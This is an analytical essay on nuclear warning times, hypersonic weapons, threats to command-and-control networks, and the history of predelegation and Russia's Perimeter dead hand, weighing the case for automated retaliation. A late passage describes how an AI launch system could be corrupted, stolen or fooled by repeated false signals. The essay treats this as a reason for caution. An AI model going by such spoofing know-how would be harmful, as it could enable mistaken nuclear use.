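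Drag slows a glider that starts gliding at 6 kilometers per second to half that speed after 6,000 kilometers. Fetter and colleagues take their flight times from this model. A glider covers 6,000 kilometers in 19 minutes, and a ballistic missile on the usual arc takes 25. Over 8,500 kilometers, the glider takes 28 minutes and the missile 31, so the glider's lead shrinks with distance. A ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory arrives two to four minutes before the glider. This comparison still favors the glider, because a real nuclear warhead could weigh half as much as the one in the model. Tracy and Wright calculate that the lighter warhead would cover 8,500 kilometers in about 21 minutes on a depressed trajectory.

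They modeled only one glider and acknowledge that its lift-to-drag ratio is fairly low. A glider with a higher ratio would fly farther and keep its speed longer. Still, their estimate of its maximum range, 7,630 kilometers, is close to an earlier independent estimate of 7,500 kilometers, and any glider will meet more drag than a warhead coasting through space.

In 2019 General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told a Senate committee that a ballistic missile takes roughly 30 minutes to arrive and that a hypersonic weapon "could be half of that", depending on its design and where it is launched. Tracy and Wright calculate a flight time of 25 minutes for a glider launched from western Russia at the eastern United States. To arrive in 15 minutes, it would have to be launched from much closer, and a ballistic missile fired from the same place would also arrive sooner. They also argue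 that defense officials tailored claims like Hyten's to win support for hypersonic programs, but flight-time calculations can't establish motive. Hyten did mention the launch point, and he may have been giving the senators the worst case.

Gliders are unlikely to slip past warning systems. The rocket that lifts a glider is as bright as any ICBM launch, and the glider gets so hot that satellites can follow it. In Tracy and Wright's model, the older American warning satellites could detect it for the first 19 minutes of the glide, or about three-quarters of its maximum gliding distance, and the newer ones for almost the whole glide. The older satellites sit above the equator and have a poorer view near the poles, which limits their ability to detect missiles coming from Russia, but some of the newer ones follow orbits that cover high latitudes well.

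### What gliders do change

Ground radar can't see over the horizon, and a glider flies low. Fetter and colleagues calculated how this would affect warning of an attack from a Russian ICBM base on the missile fields around Minot, North Dakota. The route passes almost directly over an American warning radar in Greenland, which makes this the best case for radar.

| | Ballistic missile (minutes after launch) | Glider (minutes after launch) |
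|---|---|---|
| Radar detects the weapon | 9 | 18 |
| Last order that saves the silo missiles | 23 | 20 |
| Impact | 32 | 29 |
| **Window after radar confirms the attack** | **14 minutes** | **2 minutes** |

The glider leaves the president 12 fewer minutes, three because it arrives earlier and nine because radar detects it later. This is by far the best evidence for the first step of the argument for automation, that warning time is shrinking, although Lowther and McGiffin looked for the loss elsewhere. If satellites alone were enough and the president's briefing ended at minute 10, as in Wright and Fetter's timeline, the glider would leave the president 10 minutes.

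Fetter and colleagues suspect that the United States might therefore relax the radar rule and accept two satellite readings instead, one of the rocket's exhaust and another of the hot glider, perhaps from separate satellite systems. They think this might give enough confidence. It would be a weaker check than the present one, though, because both readings would come from infrared sensors in orbit.

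This is where a machine would help most. Two minutes is hardly enough time for a president to decide, but a system with its responses approved in advance could wait for radar data and still launch in time. A president who wanted to save the silo missiles would have to act before the radar data arrived. The timings therefore support the third step, that a machine would restore the ability to retaliate, better than any argument Lowther and McGiffin made themselves. But this applies only to missiles in silos, and Russia or China would need hundreds of gliders to threaten most of the 400 American ones.

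Gliders also make it harder to tell what is under attack. Once a ballistic missile's engine stops, analysts can calculate where the warhead will land, but they can't do this for a weapon that can turn. Fetter and colleagues worry about this uncertainty in a war between NATO and Russia, where either side might use gliders with conventional warheads. A government that saw one coming might fear for its missile launchers or warning radars and fire before it knew the target. The high price of gliders adds to the danger, because the government might assume that nobody would use one on a minor target. More time would help only a little, since the target may stay uncertain until late in the flight, and software would have to guess too.

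Despite this, Fetter and colleagues call much of the alarm "unwarranted". They expect nuclear forces to remain about as likely to survive an attack as they were before gliders. A glider can also fly below the American interceptors designed to hit warheads in space, so Russia and China should be more confident that their retaliation would get through. If so, those two countries would have less reason to fear losing the ability to retaliate, which weakens the second step of the argument in their case.

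### Two different six minutes

The figure of six minutes refers to two different things in this debate. One is the flight time of a hypersonic cruise missile, which has an engine that runs all the way to the target. Lowther and McGiffin quote this figure from Rich Moore, a RAND engineer, and Defense One's *Concerns mount over spread of hypersonic technology* (2017) also reported it. The other is the time a president would have to decide what to do. Blair gives this estimate for an attack that might take half an hour to arrive.

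The two figures can't describe the same attack. In Wright and Fetter's timeline, the president hears of an attack between minutes 4 and 9, so a missile that arrived at minute 6 might leave no time to decide, let alone six minutes. Lowther and McGiffin use both figures in one essay without explaining how they relate, and a reader could easily conclude that a missile from Russia gives America six minutes.

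At the height where these missiles fly, Mach 5 is about 1.5 kilometers per second, so a missile at that speed covers about 540 kilometers in six minutes. The National Academies put Mach 5 at roughly a mile per second, which gives about 580 kilometers. A faster missile could start from farther away. *Hypersonic Weapons* (Wright and Tracy, 2023) cites reports that Russia's Tsirkon reaches Mach 6 to 8, fast enough to cover some 650 to 860 kilometers in six minutes. A Chinese prototype, the Xingkong-2, reportedly held Mach 5.5 to 6 for 400 seconds in a 2018 test, long enough to cover about 700 kilometers.

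So Moore's figure is sound if the launcher is nearby. A Mach 5 cruise missile would need 83 minutes to reach Washington from the Russian base in Wright and Fetter's example, 7,500 kilometers away, nearly three times as long as an ICBM. It also couldn't fly that far, since the Tsirkon's reported range is 400 to 1,000 kilometers and the longest-ranged designs under development reach about 2,000. To hit Washington in six minutes, a ship, submarine or aircraft would have to launch the missile from within several hundred kilometers of the city.

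Hypersonic cruise missiles greatly shorten the warning for a warship or an airfield close to the fighting. According to the Atlantic Council's *A vision for US hypersonic weapons* (2025), an ordinary cruise missile fired at a ship from several hundred miles away takes up to an hour to arrive, while a hypersonic one takes ten minutes or less. For attacks on a capital, however, there were already faster weapons than ordinary cruise missiles.

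### Submarines got there first

A submarine near the coast already poses most of the short-warning threat that people fear from hypersonic weapons. Lowther and McGiffin themselves put the flight time of a submarine-launched ballistic missile at about 15 minutes, and a flatter path, called a depressed trajectory, shortens it. According to Wright and Fetter, the US Navy tested a Trident missile on such a path in 2005, and it reportedly covered 2,200 kilometers in 11 to 12 minutes.

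Older missiles raised the same worry. A 1968 history of the US Strategic Air Command, published in part by the National Security Archive, suggested that firing on warning was "the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that existing American and ex-Soviet submarine missiles could fly flat enough to arrive in about the time bombers needed to escape or ICBMs needed to launch.

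Ten years earlier, in *Depressed Trajectories* (1982), the CIA acknowledged American fears of a surprise attack on bombers and command centers but considered Soviet use of such trajectories unlikely. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Gronlund and Wright studied the missiles' capabilities, while the CIA was estimating how Moscow would use them. A submarine also risks being found by the US Navy when it comes close to the American coast, as does a ship or submarine carrying hypersonic cruise missiles.

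Warning times of 11 or 12 minutes have been possible for decades, so if they make human decisions impossible, the problem is not new. This history makes it harder to argue that new technology has created a sudden need to automate, though it doesn't prove that short warning is safe.

### Analysts who still see a danger

Some writers expect much shorter flights. In *Speed Over Certainty*, an article for the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, Carrey warns that half an hour of warning "could soon be less than ten minutes", but gives no launch point or distance. The figure is too low by more than ten minutes for a missile fired from Russian territory at Washington, although it could be right for a launch from nearby. Carrey also cites the Chinese test of 2021, which reportedly released a glider from orbit. Wright and Fetter found this combination useless for a surprise attack,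 because a glider released from orbit would need more than 20 minutes to fly its full range.

DIACC's *Hypersonic Aircraft*, a paper for an air-power conference in the United Arab Emirates, argues that strikes from or through space "compress decision timelines" and may pressure leaders to use their weapons before they lose them. It lists Wright and Tracy among its sources, although they dispute most of the claims about speed.

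Other concerns don't depend on intercontinental flight times and are harder to dismiss. An article in the journal of JAPCC (2024), a NATO-affiliated center for air power, points out that Europe is most exposed because Russian bases are so close. Leaders there might have only a few minutes between detecting a launch and the first impact. This is plausible, and calculations about Washington don't refute it. But ballistic missiles can cover the same short distances, and Wright and Tracy find that ones with maneuvering warheads can arrive sooner than gliders. The article recommends a secure second-strike force, which would let a country ride out the attack and find out whether it was nuclear. This recommendation counts against the fourth step of the argument, that nothing less dangerous than a machine would work.

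RAND's *Hypersonic Missile Nonproliferation* is mainly about the spread of these weapons beyond the United States, Russia and China. It warns that this could lead other countries to put their strategic forces on hair-trigger alert. These are the countries for which a six-minute flight is realistic, since they may have neighbors a few hundred kilometers away and no submarines at sea. The first two steps of the argument may well be true for them.

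Sanchez (2025), in *The Counter-Silo Capabilities of Conventional Prompt Strike Weapons*, finds that if American hypersonic weapons turn out as accurate as their designers intend, they could destroy ICBMs in silos about as effectively as nuclear-armed missiles can, without a nuclear explosion. A country that relied on silo-based missiles might then fear losing them in a conventional war. This supports the second step without the first, since the threat would come from the weapons' accuracy, even if they took as long to arrive as older ones.

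### An attack disguised as a satellite launch

Satellites would see all these long-range attacks at launch, but Wright and Fetter say American analysts would probably ignore a FOBS weapon that an attacker passed off as an ordinary satellite. The warning would then begin only when an engine fired to bring the warheads down. That would leave eight or nine minutes if one rocket carried all the warheads, and as little as four if the attacker used two rockets launched hours apart. This is the only case in their paper where an attacker could hope to kill the American leadership before it acted.

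These times are upper limits, because the engine burn might at first look like a satellite changing its orbit. In the ordinary timeline, assessing a launch takes four minutes, and reaching the president and gathering advisers takes up to five more. A total of four to nine minutes could therefore leave no time for a decision. Wright and Fetter think officials probably couldn't move the president to safety in that time and might not manage to hold the conference call.

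They still consider such an attack extremely risky, and think a government would contemplate it only if it already believed that an American nuclear strike was likely. The attack could destroy only a few targets, because many simultaneous satellite launches would look suspicious. Most of the American arsenal would survive, and the attacker couldn't be sure that everyone with the authority to use it was dead. The weapon might also fail if nobody had tested it under the right conditions, and the United States would probably notice a test. Countries usually announce space launches two or three days ahead, which makes it awkward to arrange a disguised one during a crisis. This obstacle is weaker than the others, since postponements and last-minute changes are common.

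Wright and Fetter propose mostly procedural remedies. The United States, Russia and China could agree not to flight-test warheads in ways that would demonstrate a FOBS capability, and could adopt strict rules for announcing satellite launches during a crisis. The United States could also declare that it would shoot down any satellite launched in a crisis without two days' notice. That itself sounds dangerous, because the satellite might be what its owner said it was.

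Wright and Fetter's most useful suggestion is to ensure that someone with launch authority would survive. In a crisis, a presidential successor could wait at a secure site outside the capital, already briefed on the options, as reportedly happens during the State of the Union address. An attacker who knew this would have much less to gain from killing the president.

A machine that fired on warning would be a bad way to respond to a disguised attack. To act within four minutes, it would have to treat an unexpected engine burn by a supposed satellite as the start of a nuclear war, even though China and Russia launched 110 rockets into space in 2025. A dead hand that waited for nuclear explosions would avoid that mistake, but so would the successor at the secure site, who could also find out who was responsible before deciding whether to retaliate.

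## Threats to command systems and ways to survive them

A successor at a secure site can order retaliation only if the site can still receive warning and send orders to the forces. Lowther's fear that both the "thick line" and the "thin line" could fail does not depend on missiles being faster than they were in 1970. Arceneaux (2023) points out in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that much of the writing on nuclear strategy treats second-strike capability as easy to obtain. A state with weak command and control may lack that capability, however many of its weapons survive.

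### Many weapons, few ways to reach them

The United States has 400 land-based missiles and 14 missile submarines, but much less equipment for commanding them. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists six infrared warning satellites, a main family of warning radars at five sites, and four E-4B aircraft used as flying command centers. The network has more than 250 components, so an attacker couldn't disable it with a few hits. But the components do different jobs, and losing all the ones that do a single job could be enough to disable it.

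The Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* lists four jobs of a command system: detecting and assessing an attack, connecting the president with advisers, sending the order, and keeping control of the forces that survive. The first three happen in sequence, and a failure in any of them can stop retaliation.

An attacker might try to weaken retaliation even if it could not prevent it. According to Nautilus Institute's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*, many American war games in the Cold War began with a Soviet nuclear salvo against Washington and nuclear explosions high over Nebraska to knock out power and telephones. The expected result was a "ragged" response, weaker than an undamaged force could deliver. A leader who already thought war was coming might strike first for that advantage, though it is hard to believe that a leader would otherwise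 start a nuclear war for it.

### What each attack would cut

Losing the warning satellites could shorten a president's decision time more than any of the new missiles. In an ordinary ICBM attack, the president has about eleven minutes to decide before it is too late to save all the silo missiles. If radar were the first to detect the attack, nine minutes later than satellites would, the president would have two minutes. In a glider attack, which radar detects at minute 18, the deadline would pass before the briefing ended. This is a worst case, because losing the satellites would itself be a warning, and officers might call the president before radar detected anything.

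Russia and China have each destroyed one of their own satellites in a test, and a speaker at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing (2026) cited such tests as evidence of the danger. Those satellites were in low orbits, but the most important American ones are much higher. Acton (2019) writes in *For Better or For Worse* that both countries are developing weapons to reach the higher orbits. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, lists Russia's pursuit of a nuclear anti-satellite weapon among current threats. In *Resilience from Above*, Garretson (2026) suggests preparing for a nuclear explosion in space with hardened spare satellites in orbit, rapid replacement launches, and aircraft or ground equipment that could take over from lost satellites. Rapid launches would help in a long war but not in the first half hour.

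Jamming drowns out a radio signal with noise. It leaves the equipment intact, so communication can resume when the jamming stops. A few minutes of jamming could be enough to prevent a launch on warning, but the jammer would have to keep working for days to block orders to a submarine that can wait for days. Outsiders can't tell how well the hardened links would resist jamming, because the performance data are classified.

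Cyber intrusion could affect any of the four jobs. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) describes two routes. An attacker could plant malicious code in hardware or software before the military buys it, which can work even on systems with no outside connection. Or the attacker could feed false data into the warning system (spoofing) to hide real missiles or show missiles that don't exist. Falcone and colleagues think a major nuclear power would be more likely to hide missiles, while terrorists or a weaker state might fake them to start a war between others.

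The evidence that cyberattacks threaten nuclear command systems is indirect. Russia and China have targeted power grids and nuclear facilities, and states have good reason to hide their best cyber weapons until they use them. The risk is probably growing as digital systems replace analog ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) predicts that this change will bring more speed and resilience, but also "unprecedented vulnerabilities". Cyberattacks are also hard to trace. IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, advises planners to assume that they won't know at once who is responsible and that some of their information will be wrong.

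A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electronics and power lines over a wide area. Because it threatens command posts and the links between them all at once, backup systems of the same kind protect against it less than against any other attack. American engineers strengthened protection against it in the 1980s, during the last major upgrade of the whole command system. Cortino and Murphy report that experts often doubt whether links meant to survive an attack would do so.

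### Attacks by an enemy who isn't planning a nuclear war

Any of these attacks could be preparation for a nuclear strike. Acton, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy program, argues that some could also come from an enemy trying to win a conventional war. Armies increasingly use the same satellites, radars and radio links for nuclear and conventional war. Acton calls this problem "entanglement", and an attack made on shared equipment to gain a conventional advantage an "incidental attack".

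He says the danger is growing for four reasons. Conventional and cyber weapons are getting better at hitting command systems. The United States, and probably Russia and China, rely more on shared equipment. Cost-cutting since the Cold War has left the American system with fewer backups. And all three countries have war plans that involve attacking an opponent's command systems.

Gliders increase the threat to warning satellites. Satellites track gliders much better than ground radars do, so if the United States deployed conventional gliders, Russia's warning satellites would help it defend against conventional attacks. American commanders would then have a reason to destroy those satellites in a non-nuclear war.

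In May 2024 Ukraine apparently struck two Russian early-warning radars, at Armavir and Orsk, and severely damaged the one at Armavir. Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, suggests that Ukraine may have hit Armavir because the radar could detect some of its American-supplied ballistic missiles. That can't explain the attack on Orsk, which is too far away to have helped Russia in the fighting. Russian doctrine allows for nuclear use in response to conventional attacks on nuclear command systems, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Acton thinks the damage to Russia's warning was probably small because the system had some redundancy. He is more worried that Moscow would expect further attacks, or suspect Washington of ordering the attacks in preparation for a nuclear war.

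The Trump administration made a similar threat in its 2018 review of nuclear policy, which raised the possibility of answering conventional attacks on nuclear command systems with nuclear weapons. Acton objected in War on the Rocks that the threat makes some sense only if such an attack must mean that the attacker is preparing a nuclear strike. American warning satellites also trigger defenses against conventional missiles, so an enemy could have another reason to attack them.

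Entanglement supports the second step of the argument for automation, that a state may lose its ability to retaliate, independently of the first step. A country could lose its warning radars to weapons as slow as drones over several weeks of conventional war.

### An old network under repair

Official reviews have criticized the American command system for years. A 2015 Pentagon review recommended fixing several problems, including scattered responsibility for nuclear command systems, according to Congress's audit office (GAO, 2018). In 2018 the defense secretary put Strategic Command in charge of these systems. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of $154 billion for maintaining and modernizing them from 2025 through 2034.

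| Present system | Dates from | Replacement | Timing | 2026 budget request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-4B flying command center | 1970s | E-4C | mid to late 2030s | $1.8 billion |
| E-6B aircraft, which relays orders to submarines | 1989 | E-130J | E-6B to fly until 2038 | $1.2 billion |
| Infrared warning satellites | 2011 | Next-Gen OPIR | first launch planned for 2026 | $3.5 billion, plus $9.4 billion expected from a separate law |
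| Hardened communications satellites | 2010 | Evolved Strategic SATCOM | no public date | $1.3 billion |

The sums for satellites cover missile warning and tracking from space in general. Age alone doesn't make a system unreliable, and an old analog radio may be harder to hack than its successor. A more worrying problem is that the E-6B's replacement, the E-130J, won't take over one of its jobs, launching land-based missiles by remote control if their ground crews lose contact. As of December 2025, the Air Force had only announced a meeting with companies that might build another aircraft for that job.

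It is uncertain whether the system would work in a war. The Air Force tests remote launches from aircraft every year and simulates launches from silos twice a year. But Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, a study of Strategic Command's testing rules, concludes that the overall probability that an order would be carried out is unknown. It adds that the test methods may overstate wartime reliability. This seems likely, because tests can't reproduce wartime conditions such as the loss of half the satellites and the destruction of Washington.

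### Remedies that leave people in charge

Some command posts are airborne or mobile because an attacker knows where the fixed ones are. Acton considers aircraft the least vulnerable means of communication at present, but they are expensive, as the table shows, and a plane on a runway is as easy to hit as a building. Acton also expects that long-range hypersonic interceptors could one day threaten them in the air. Even an aircraft with working radios is of little use unless it can reach somebody with the authority to give an order.

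Dispersing presidential successors in a crisis would leave someone alive to order retaliation, at little cost in new equipment. But Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral who commanded NORAD, warns in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* that if the president is killed, getting a valid decision from a successor would be very difficult. Officers would have to work out who was alive and next in line, then contact and brief that person. HSToday's *Preparing for a Bad Day* notes that plans for keeping the government running depend on the same command network. Dispersal therefore works only if that network's communication links survive, and it doesn't help against a surprise attack in calm times, when successors are at their usual workplaces.

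Redundant links address that weakness, and after Armavir there is some evidence that redundancy works. Cost is an obstacle, as the savings Acton describes show, because a second network that nobody uses in peacetime is an obvious target for budget cuts. Extra links also help only if they fail for different reasons. If ten radios share the same flawed chip, a hacker could disable all of them the same way. A state could also keep its nuclear links separate from its conventional ones, which would give an enemy less reason to attack the nuclear links in a conventional war, but sharing equipment is cheaper.

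Another approach, which Winnefeld calls "decide under attack", is to let a president decide early and have the forces act later. On receiving a warning, the president could order a retaliation that submarines, bombers and any surviving land-based missiles would carry out a few hours later. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, but the retaliation would go ahead if the attack was real and killed the president. Winnefeld, who has watched many exercises, thinks a president would probably be uncertain in those first minutes, so being able to cancel the order would be very useful.

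The plan has a serious drawback. At present, if a president hesitates and communications then fail, nothing launches. Under the plan, the same failure after a president had given a delayed order would lead to a nuclear strike. Winnefeld considers the risk minuscule because three things would have to coincide: a false warning, a presidential order, and the loss of either the command system or the president with no successor available. He would be right if the three were independent, but one attacker could cause all of them. Falcone and colleagues, who support the plan, acknowledge that someone might fake an attack on several warning systems at once and then cut communications after the order. They answer that the delay allows time to check, and that other means of communication would still work because no warheads had landed. This answer is good in peacetime but weaker during a conventional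 war that has already damaged the shared satellites.

A country that stopped relying on launch on warning would not have to decide within minutes whether to retaliate. According to Falcone and colleagues, simulations by MIT researchers suggest that hundreds of American silo missiles would probably survive a Russian first strike. The United States might even have more warheads for each remaining target than before the strike, since many Russian silos would be empty. Acton adds that incidental attacks on warning systems would be less dangerous if Russia or the United States relied less on early launch, because losing a radar would no longer mean losing the chance to retaliate.

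Giving up the option to launch promptly would risk losing some silo missiles. It would also demand more of the command system, which would have to work after an attack rather than for the half hour before it. Riding out an attack therefore makes little sense without the aircraft, successors and spare links.

Fail-safe reviews look for faults that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) finds that only the United States is known to have carried out comprehensive ones. The first ran from 1990 to 1992 under former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick. *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (NTI, 2026) says the reviewers considered coded locks for nuclear weapons at sea and devices to destroy weapons after launch. The Navy had fitted locks to its missile submarines by 1996 or 1997. The destruct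 devices could stop a mistaken strike, but an enemy who learned the codes could use them to stop a real one. There is little public information about what happened to them.

Cortino and Murphy describe the "always/never" rule, under which weapons must always fire when the president orders it and never otherwise. Because the locks require codes from outside, a submarine crew can't start a war by itself, but it can't retaliate by itself either. O'Brien's proposal to give American captains a letter of last resort would therefore require putting the codes on board, which would undo much of the locks' benefit.

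Congress required a second review in its 2022 defense law. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress hadn't yet heard the results, but *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), states that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing. NTI is probably right, since it worked with Congress to get the review. The findings remain secret. Reviews cost little and need no agreement with an adversary, but they harden command systems only if a government acts on them, and outsiders can rarely tell if it has. They can also go out of date. NTI wants new ones because earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, which may not hold once AI is part of them.

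### What only a machine could do

A machine could take over the decision to retaliate, but it would still need sensors to detect the attack and communication links to transmit its orders. Anti-satellite weapons, jamming and electromagnetic pulse would therefore disrupt an automated system much as they would disrupt a president's ability to command. Its special advantage is that it could still order retaliation after a decapitation strike killed the country's leaders, but a successor, a letter of instructions in a safe, a delayed order or a commander with predelegated authority could also make that possible.

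The remaining case is a glider attack on missile silos, in which only a machine could wait for radar and still be sure of launching in time. This matters to a state that cannot do without its silo missiles. The United States can do without them, so in its case the fourth step of the argument, that nothing less dangerous would work, looks false. A poorer state with no submarines might find the step more convincing, though it could also put its missiles on trucks.

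That state would still have to protect its machine from intruders. SIPRI warns that attackers can corrupt an AI system's judgment, extract sensitive data from it, or disable it at a crucial moment. Theft may be the most underrated of these dangers, because an enemy with a copy of the software could privately test thousands of false signals until one fooled it, which nobody can do with a president. Training is another weakness. Falcone and colleagues worry that software trained too closely on known Russian and Chinese missiles could misread a new North Korean one. Shanahan adds that errors could spread between connected systems, and the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 of these in nuclear command.

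False data can fool people too, and the usual protection is a second kind of sensor. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* judges that China is unlikely to keep automated retaliation in its launch-on-warning system. But it finds that Chinese interest in merging data from different sensors, and optimism that AI can recognize false alarms, could undermine independent confirmation of an attack.

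The designers of an automated system would also have to decide what it should do when a sensor or link goes silent. If the system treats silence as evidence of an attack, a strike like the one on Armavir could move it closer to launching nuclear weapons during a conventional war. If it ignores silence, an enemy can disable it by blinding its sensors or cutting its links. A dead hand that also waits for signs of nuclear explosions on home territory is less likely to launch during a conventional war, but a nuclear burst high above the country could cut its communications without setting off the sensors that measure ground shock and air pressure. An officer in a bunker could lose contact in the same way, but could try to restore it with another radio.

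## What states did when warning time shrank

Governments already chose between relying on officers and relying on machines when missiles replaced bombers and warning time fell from hours to half an hour or less. If short warning pushes leaders toward automated launch, some of them should have built it then. What they did instead is evidence mainly about the last two steps of the argument, that nothing less dangerous would work and that leaders would accept losing control.

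### America trusted a few generals

In March 1956, before anyone had tested an intercontinental missile, President Eisenhower asked the State and Defense Departments for a policy on predelegation, which would let commanders use nuclear weapons without a fresh presidential decision. He approved instructions for air defense forces later that year, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). In late 1959 he approved instructions for the commanders of American forces in the Atlantic and Europe and of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

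Documents the National Security Archive later obtained show the limits of this permission. Commanders could act without consulting the president only against military targets high in the air or out at sea, such as approaching bombers or a submarine about to fire. If the Soviet Union struck the United States, commanders had to make every effort to reach the president first. The head of the Strategic Air Command could order an attack on Soviet territory only if that failed. A general whose troops came under attack overseas could use nuclear weapons against the attackers, but not against the Soviet Union unless America was under attack too. Eisenhower also insisted that a commander know "in fact" that a nuclear attack on the continental United States had occurred, so the rule for striking the Soviet Union was close to an explosion trigger, with a general rather than sensors confirming the attack.

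Eisenhower's successors disliked predelegation but kept it. In January 1961 President Kennedy's aide McGeorge Bundy warned him that a subordinate who couldn't reach him might start a nuclear war. After the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara concluded that predelegation was not in the American interest, because a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. He still recommended renewing it in March 1964, presumably because he thought that having no plan for the president's death was worse.

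*U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes a serious mistake in the instructions in force until October 1968, code-named Furtherance. If the president died or disappeared during an attack, commanders were to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever country was responsible. President Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing this, and his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told him, "This was dangerous." The next day, Johnson approved a revision that allowed a limited response against the country responsible, and a conventional response to a conventional attack.

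Presidents have chosen nuclear responses in advance before, which is the closest historical test of Lowther and McGiffin's idea that they should. Several presidents left in place a rule under which the United States could have destroyed China in response to a Soviet attack, even if China had done nothing. A general might have balked at that order, or at least phoned someone first, but software with the same instructions would have carried them out.

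Other measures gave leaders more time or provided backup commanders. From 1961 to 1990 the Strategic Air Command always had an aircraft, code-named Looking Glass, in the air with a general on board who could take over if the headquarters on the ground was destroyed. The command's bombers could also take off on warning and turn back unless they received a further order, so launching them on a false alarm would not start a war. From the 1960s the United States had rockets that could broadcast launch orders from high above the missile fields. The Soviet Union later built its dead hand system around similar rockets, but the American ones transmitted orders that people had given.

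### Launch on warning came with more warning

In the early 1960s, new radars offered the United States about 15 minutes' notice of a missile attack. McNamara told a senator in 1961 that this was enough time to assess the warning, hold an emergency conference with the president, and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles. But a witness cited by the National Security Archive recalled him furiously telling an Air Force general that the country would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that meant buying 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive an attack.

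In the early 1970s, infrared satellites roughly doubled American warning time, to nearly 30 minutes. Launching under attack looked practical only after this increase, and by the end of the decade the US war plan included it as an option. The United States adopted the option because of the growing threat to its missile silos. American officials expected the Soviet Union to put several accurate warheads on each of its largest missiles, which would endanger the silos regardless of the warheads' flight time.

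In 1970 Paul Nitze, a veteran official and arms negotiator, saw three ways to deal with shorter warning times: build a first-strike capability, launch on warning, or abandon land-based missiles and move entirely to sea. He did not list automated launch. He called launching on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis but thought Washington might be forced into it.

Officials kept arguing about the option to launch under attack after it entered the war plan. William Odom, a White House military aide, wanted to cancel it in 1979. He thought the sensors couldn't reliably show that the missile fields were under attack, and he pointed out that the American missiles would be flying toward empty Soviet silos. Explosions from the first American salvo might also destroy the missiles in the next. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, wanted the option because it would make attacking American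 silos a poor gamble for Moscow.

Under President Reagan's 1981 directive, the United States would not rely irrevocably on launching on warning, but it would leave Soviet planners uncertain about what it might do. This uncertainty provided much of the deterrent value of a commitment to launch on warning without binding the United States to do so. A government could hope for the same benefit from a rumor that it had automated its forces. In the American system, computers processed the warning data, but the president still decided whether to launch.

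### Moscow feared a missile that may not have reached it

In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in West Germany, along with 464 slower cruise missiles in several countries. It was responding to the SS-20, a new Soviet missile aimed at Europe. The Pershing II was accurate enough to threaten command bunkers, and Soviet officials put its flight time to Moscow at well under ten minutes.

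Soviet planners were probably too pessimistic about the Pershing II. For short ranges, a missile on an ordinary arc takes roughly √(2*R*/*g*) seconds to land, where *R* is the range in meters and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 meters per second squared. (The formula ignores the curve of the Earth and the time the engine burns.) The formula gives about ten minutes for 1,800 kilometers, the range the United States stated for the missile. That range would have left it short of Moscow, but Soviet planners credited it with about 2,500 kilometers, enough to reach the city. The Soviet government would have acted on that estimate, and even a ten-minute flight would have been frightening.

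Soviet fear of a pre-emptive nuclear strike seems to have been real during the war scare of 1983. The National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* describes American records showing that Soviet military leaders believed they were vulnerable to one. That year, NATO rehearsed nuclear release in an exercise called Able Archer, weeks after a Soviet satellite gave a false alarm. An American general, Leonard Perroots, later warned that the exercise, held before the first Pershing II missiles arrived, could have led to a potentially disastrous situation.

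The Soviet Union began work on Perimeter, its "dead hand" system, in 1974, carried out a full test in November 1984 and put it on duty in 1985. The work started five years before NATO decided to deploy the Pershing II, so that missile can't have been the original reason for it. Soviet planners already had American submarines and increasingly accurate missiles to worry about. The Pershing II may still have sped up Perimeter's development and made leaders more willing to accept it.

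*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reconstructs how the system worked from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. American officials confirmed key details.

1. The General Staff, the highest military body, switched the system on from a mock war room in Leningrad. It sent part of the missile unlocking codes to a radio station near Moscow, which could then work without further orders.
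2. The station sent a launch order to a communications rocket at a test site in southern Russia. In a war it would do this only after losing contact with the General Staff and detecting nuclear explosions.
3. The rocket took off by itself and broadcast the order as it flew.
4. A heavy SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan received the signal and flew to a target area in Kamchatka, on the Pacific coast.

In a real war, Perimeter's command rockets would have flown over all the Soviet missile fields for about 30 minutes, transmitting launch orders, and the missiles would have fired without any help from their crews. Perimeter therefore automated carrying out a launch order as much as deciding to launch, so a strike would no longer depend on thousands of officers who might hesitate to turn a key.

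### How much was left to the officers in the bunker

Former insiders disagree about the role of the people near the start of this chain. Blair said a small team had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and everything else was automatic. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped build the system, gave a fuller description to the journalist Nicholas Thompson. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that officials had to turn Perimeter on in a crisis before it would monitor for explosions. In Thompson's account, which Schwartz and Horowitz follow, the officers in the bunker then received the authority to launch.

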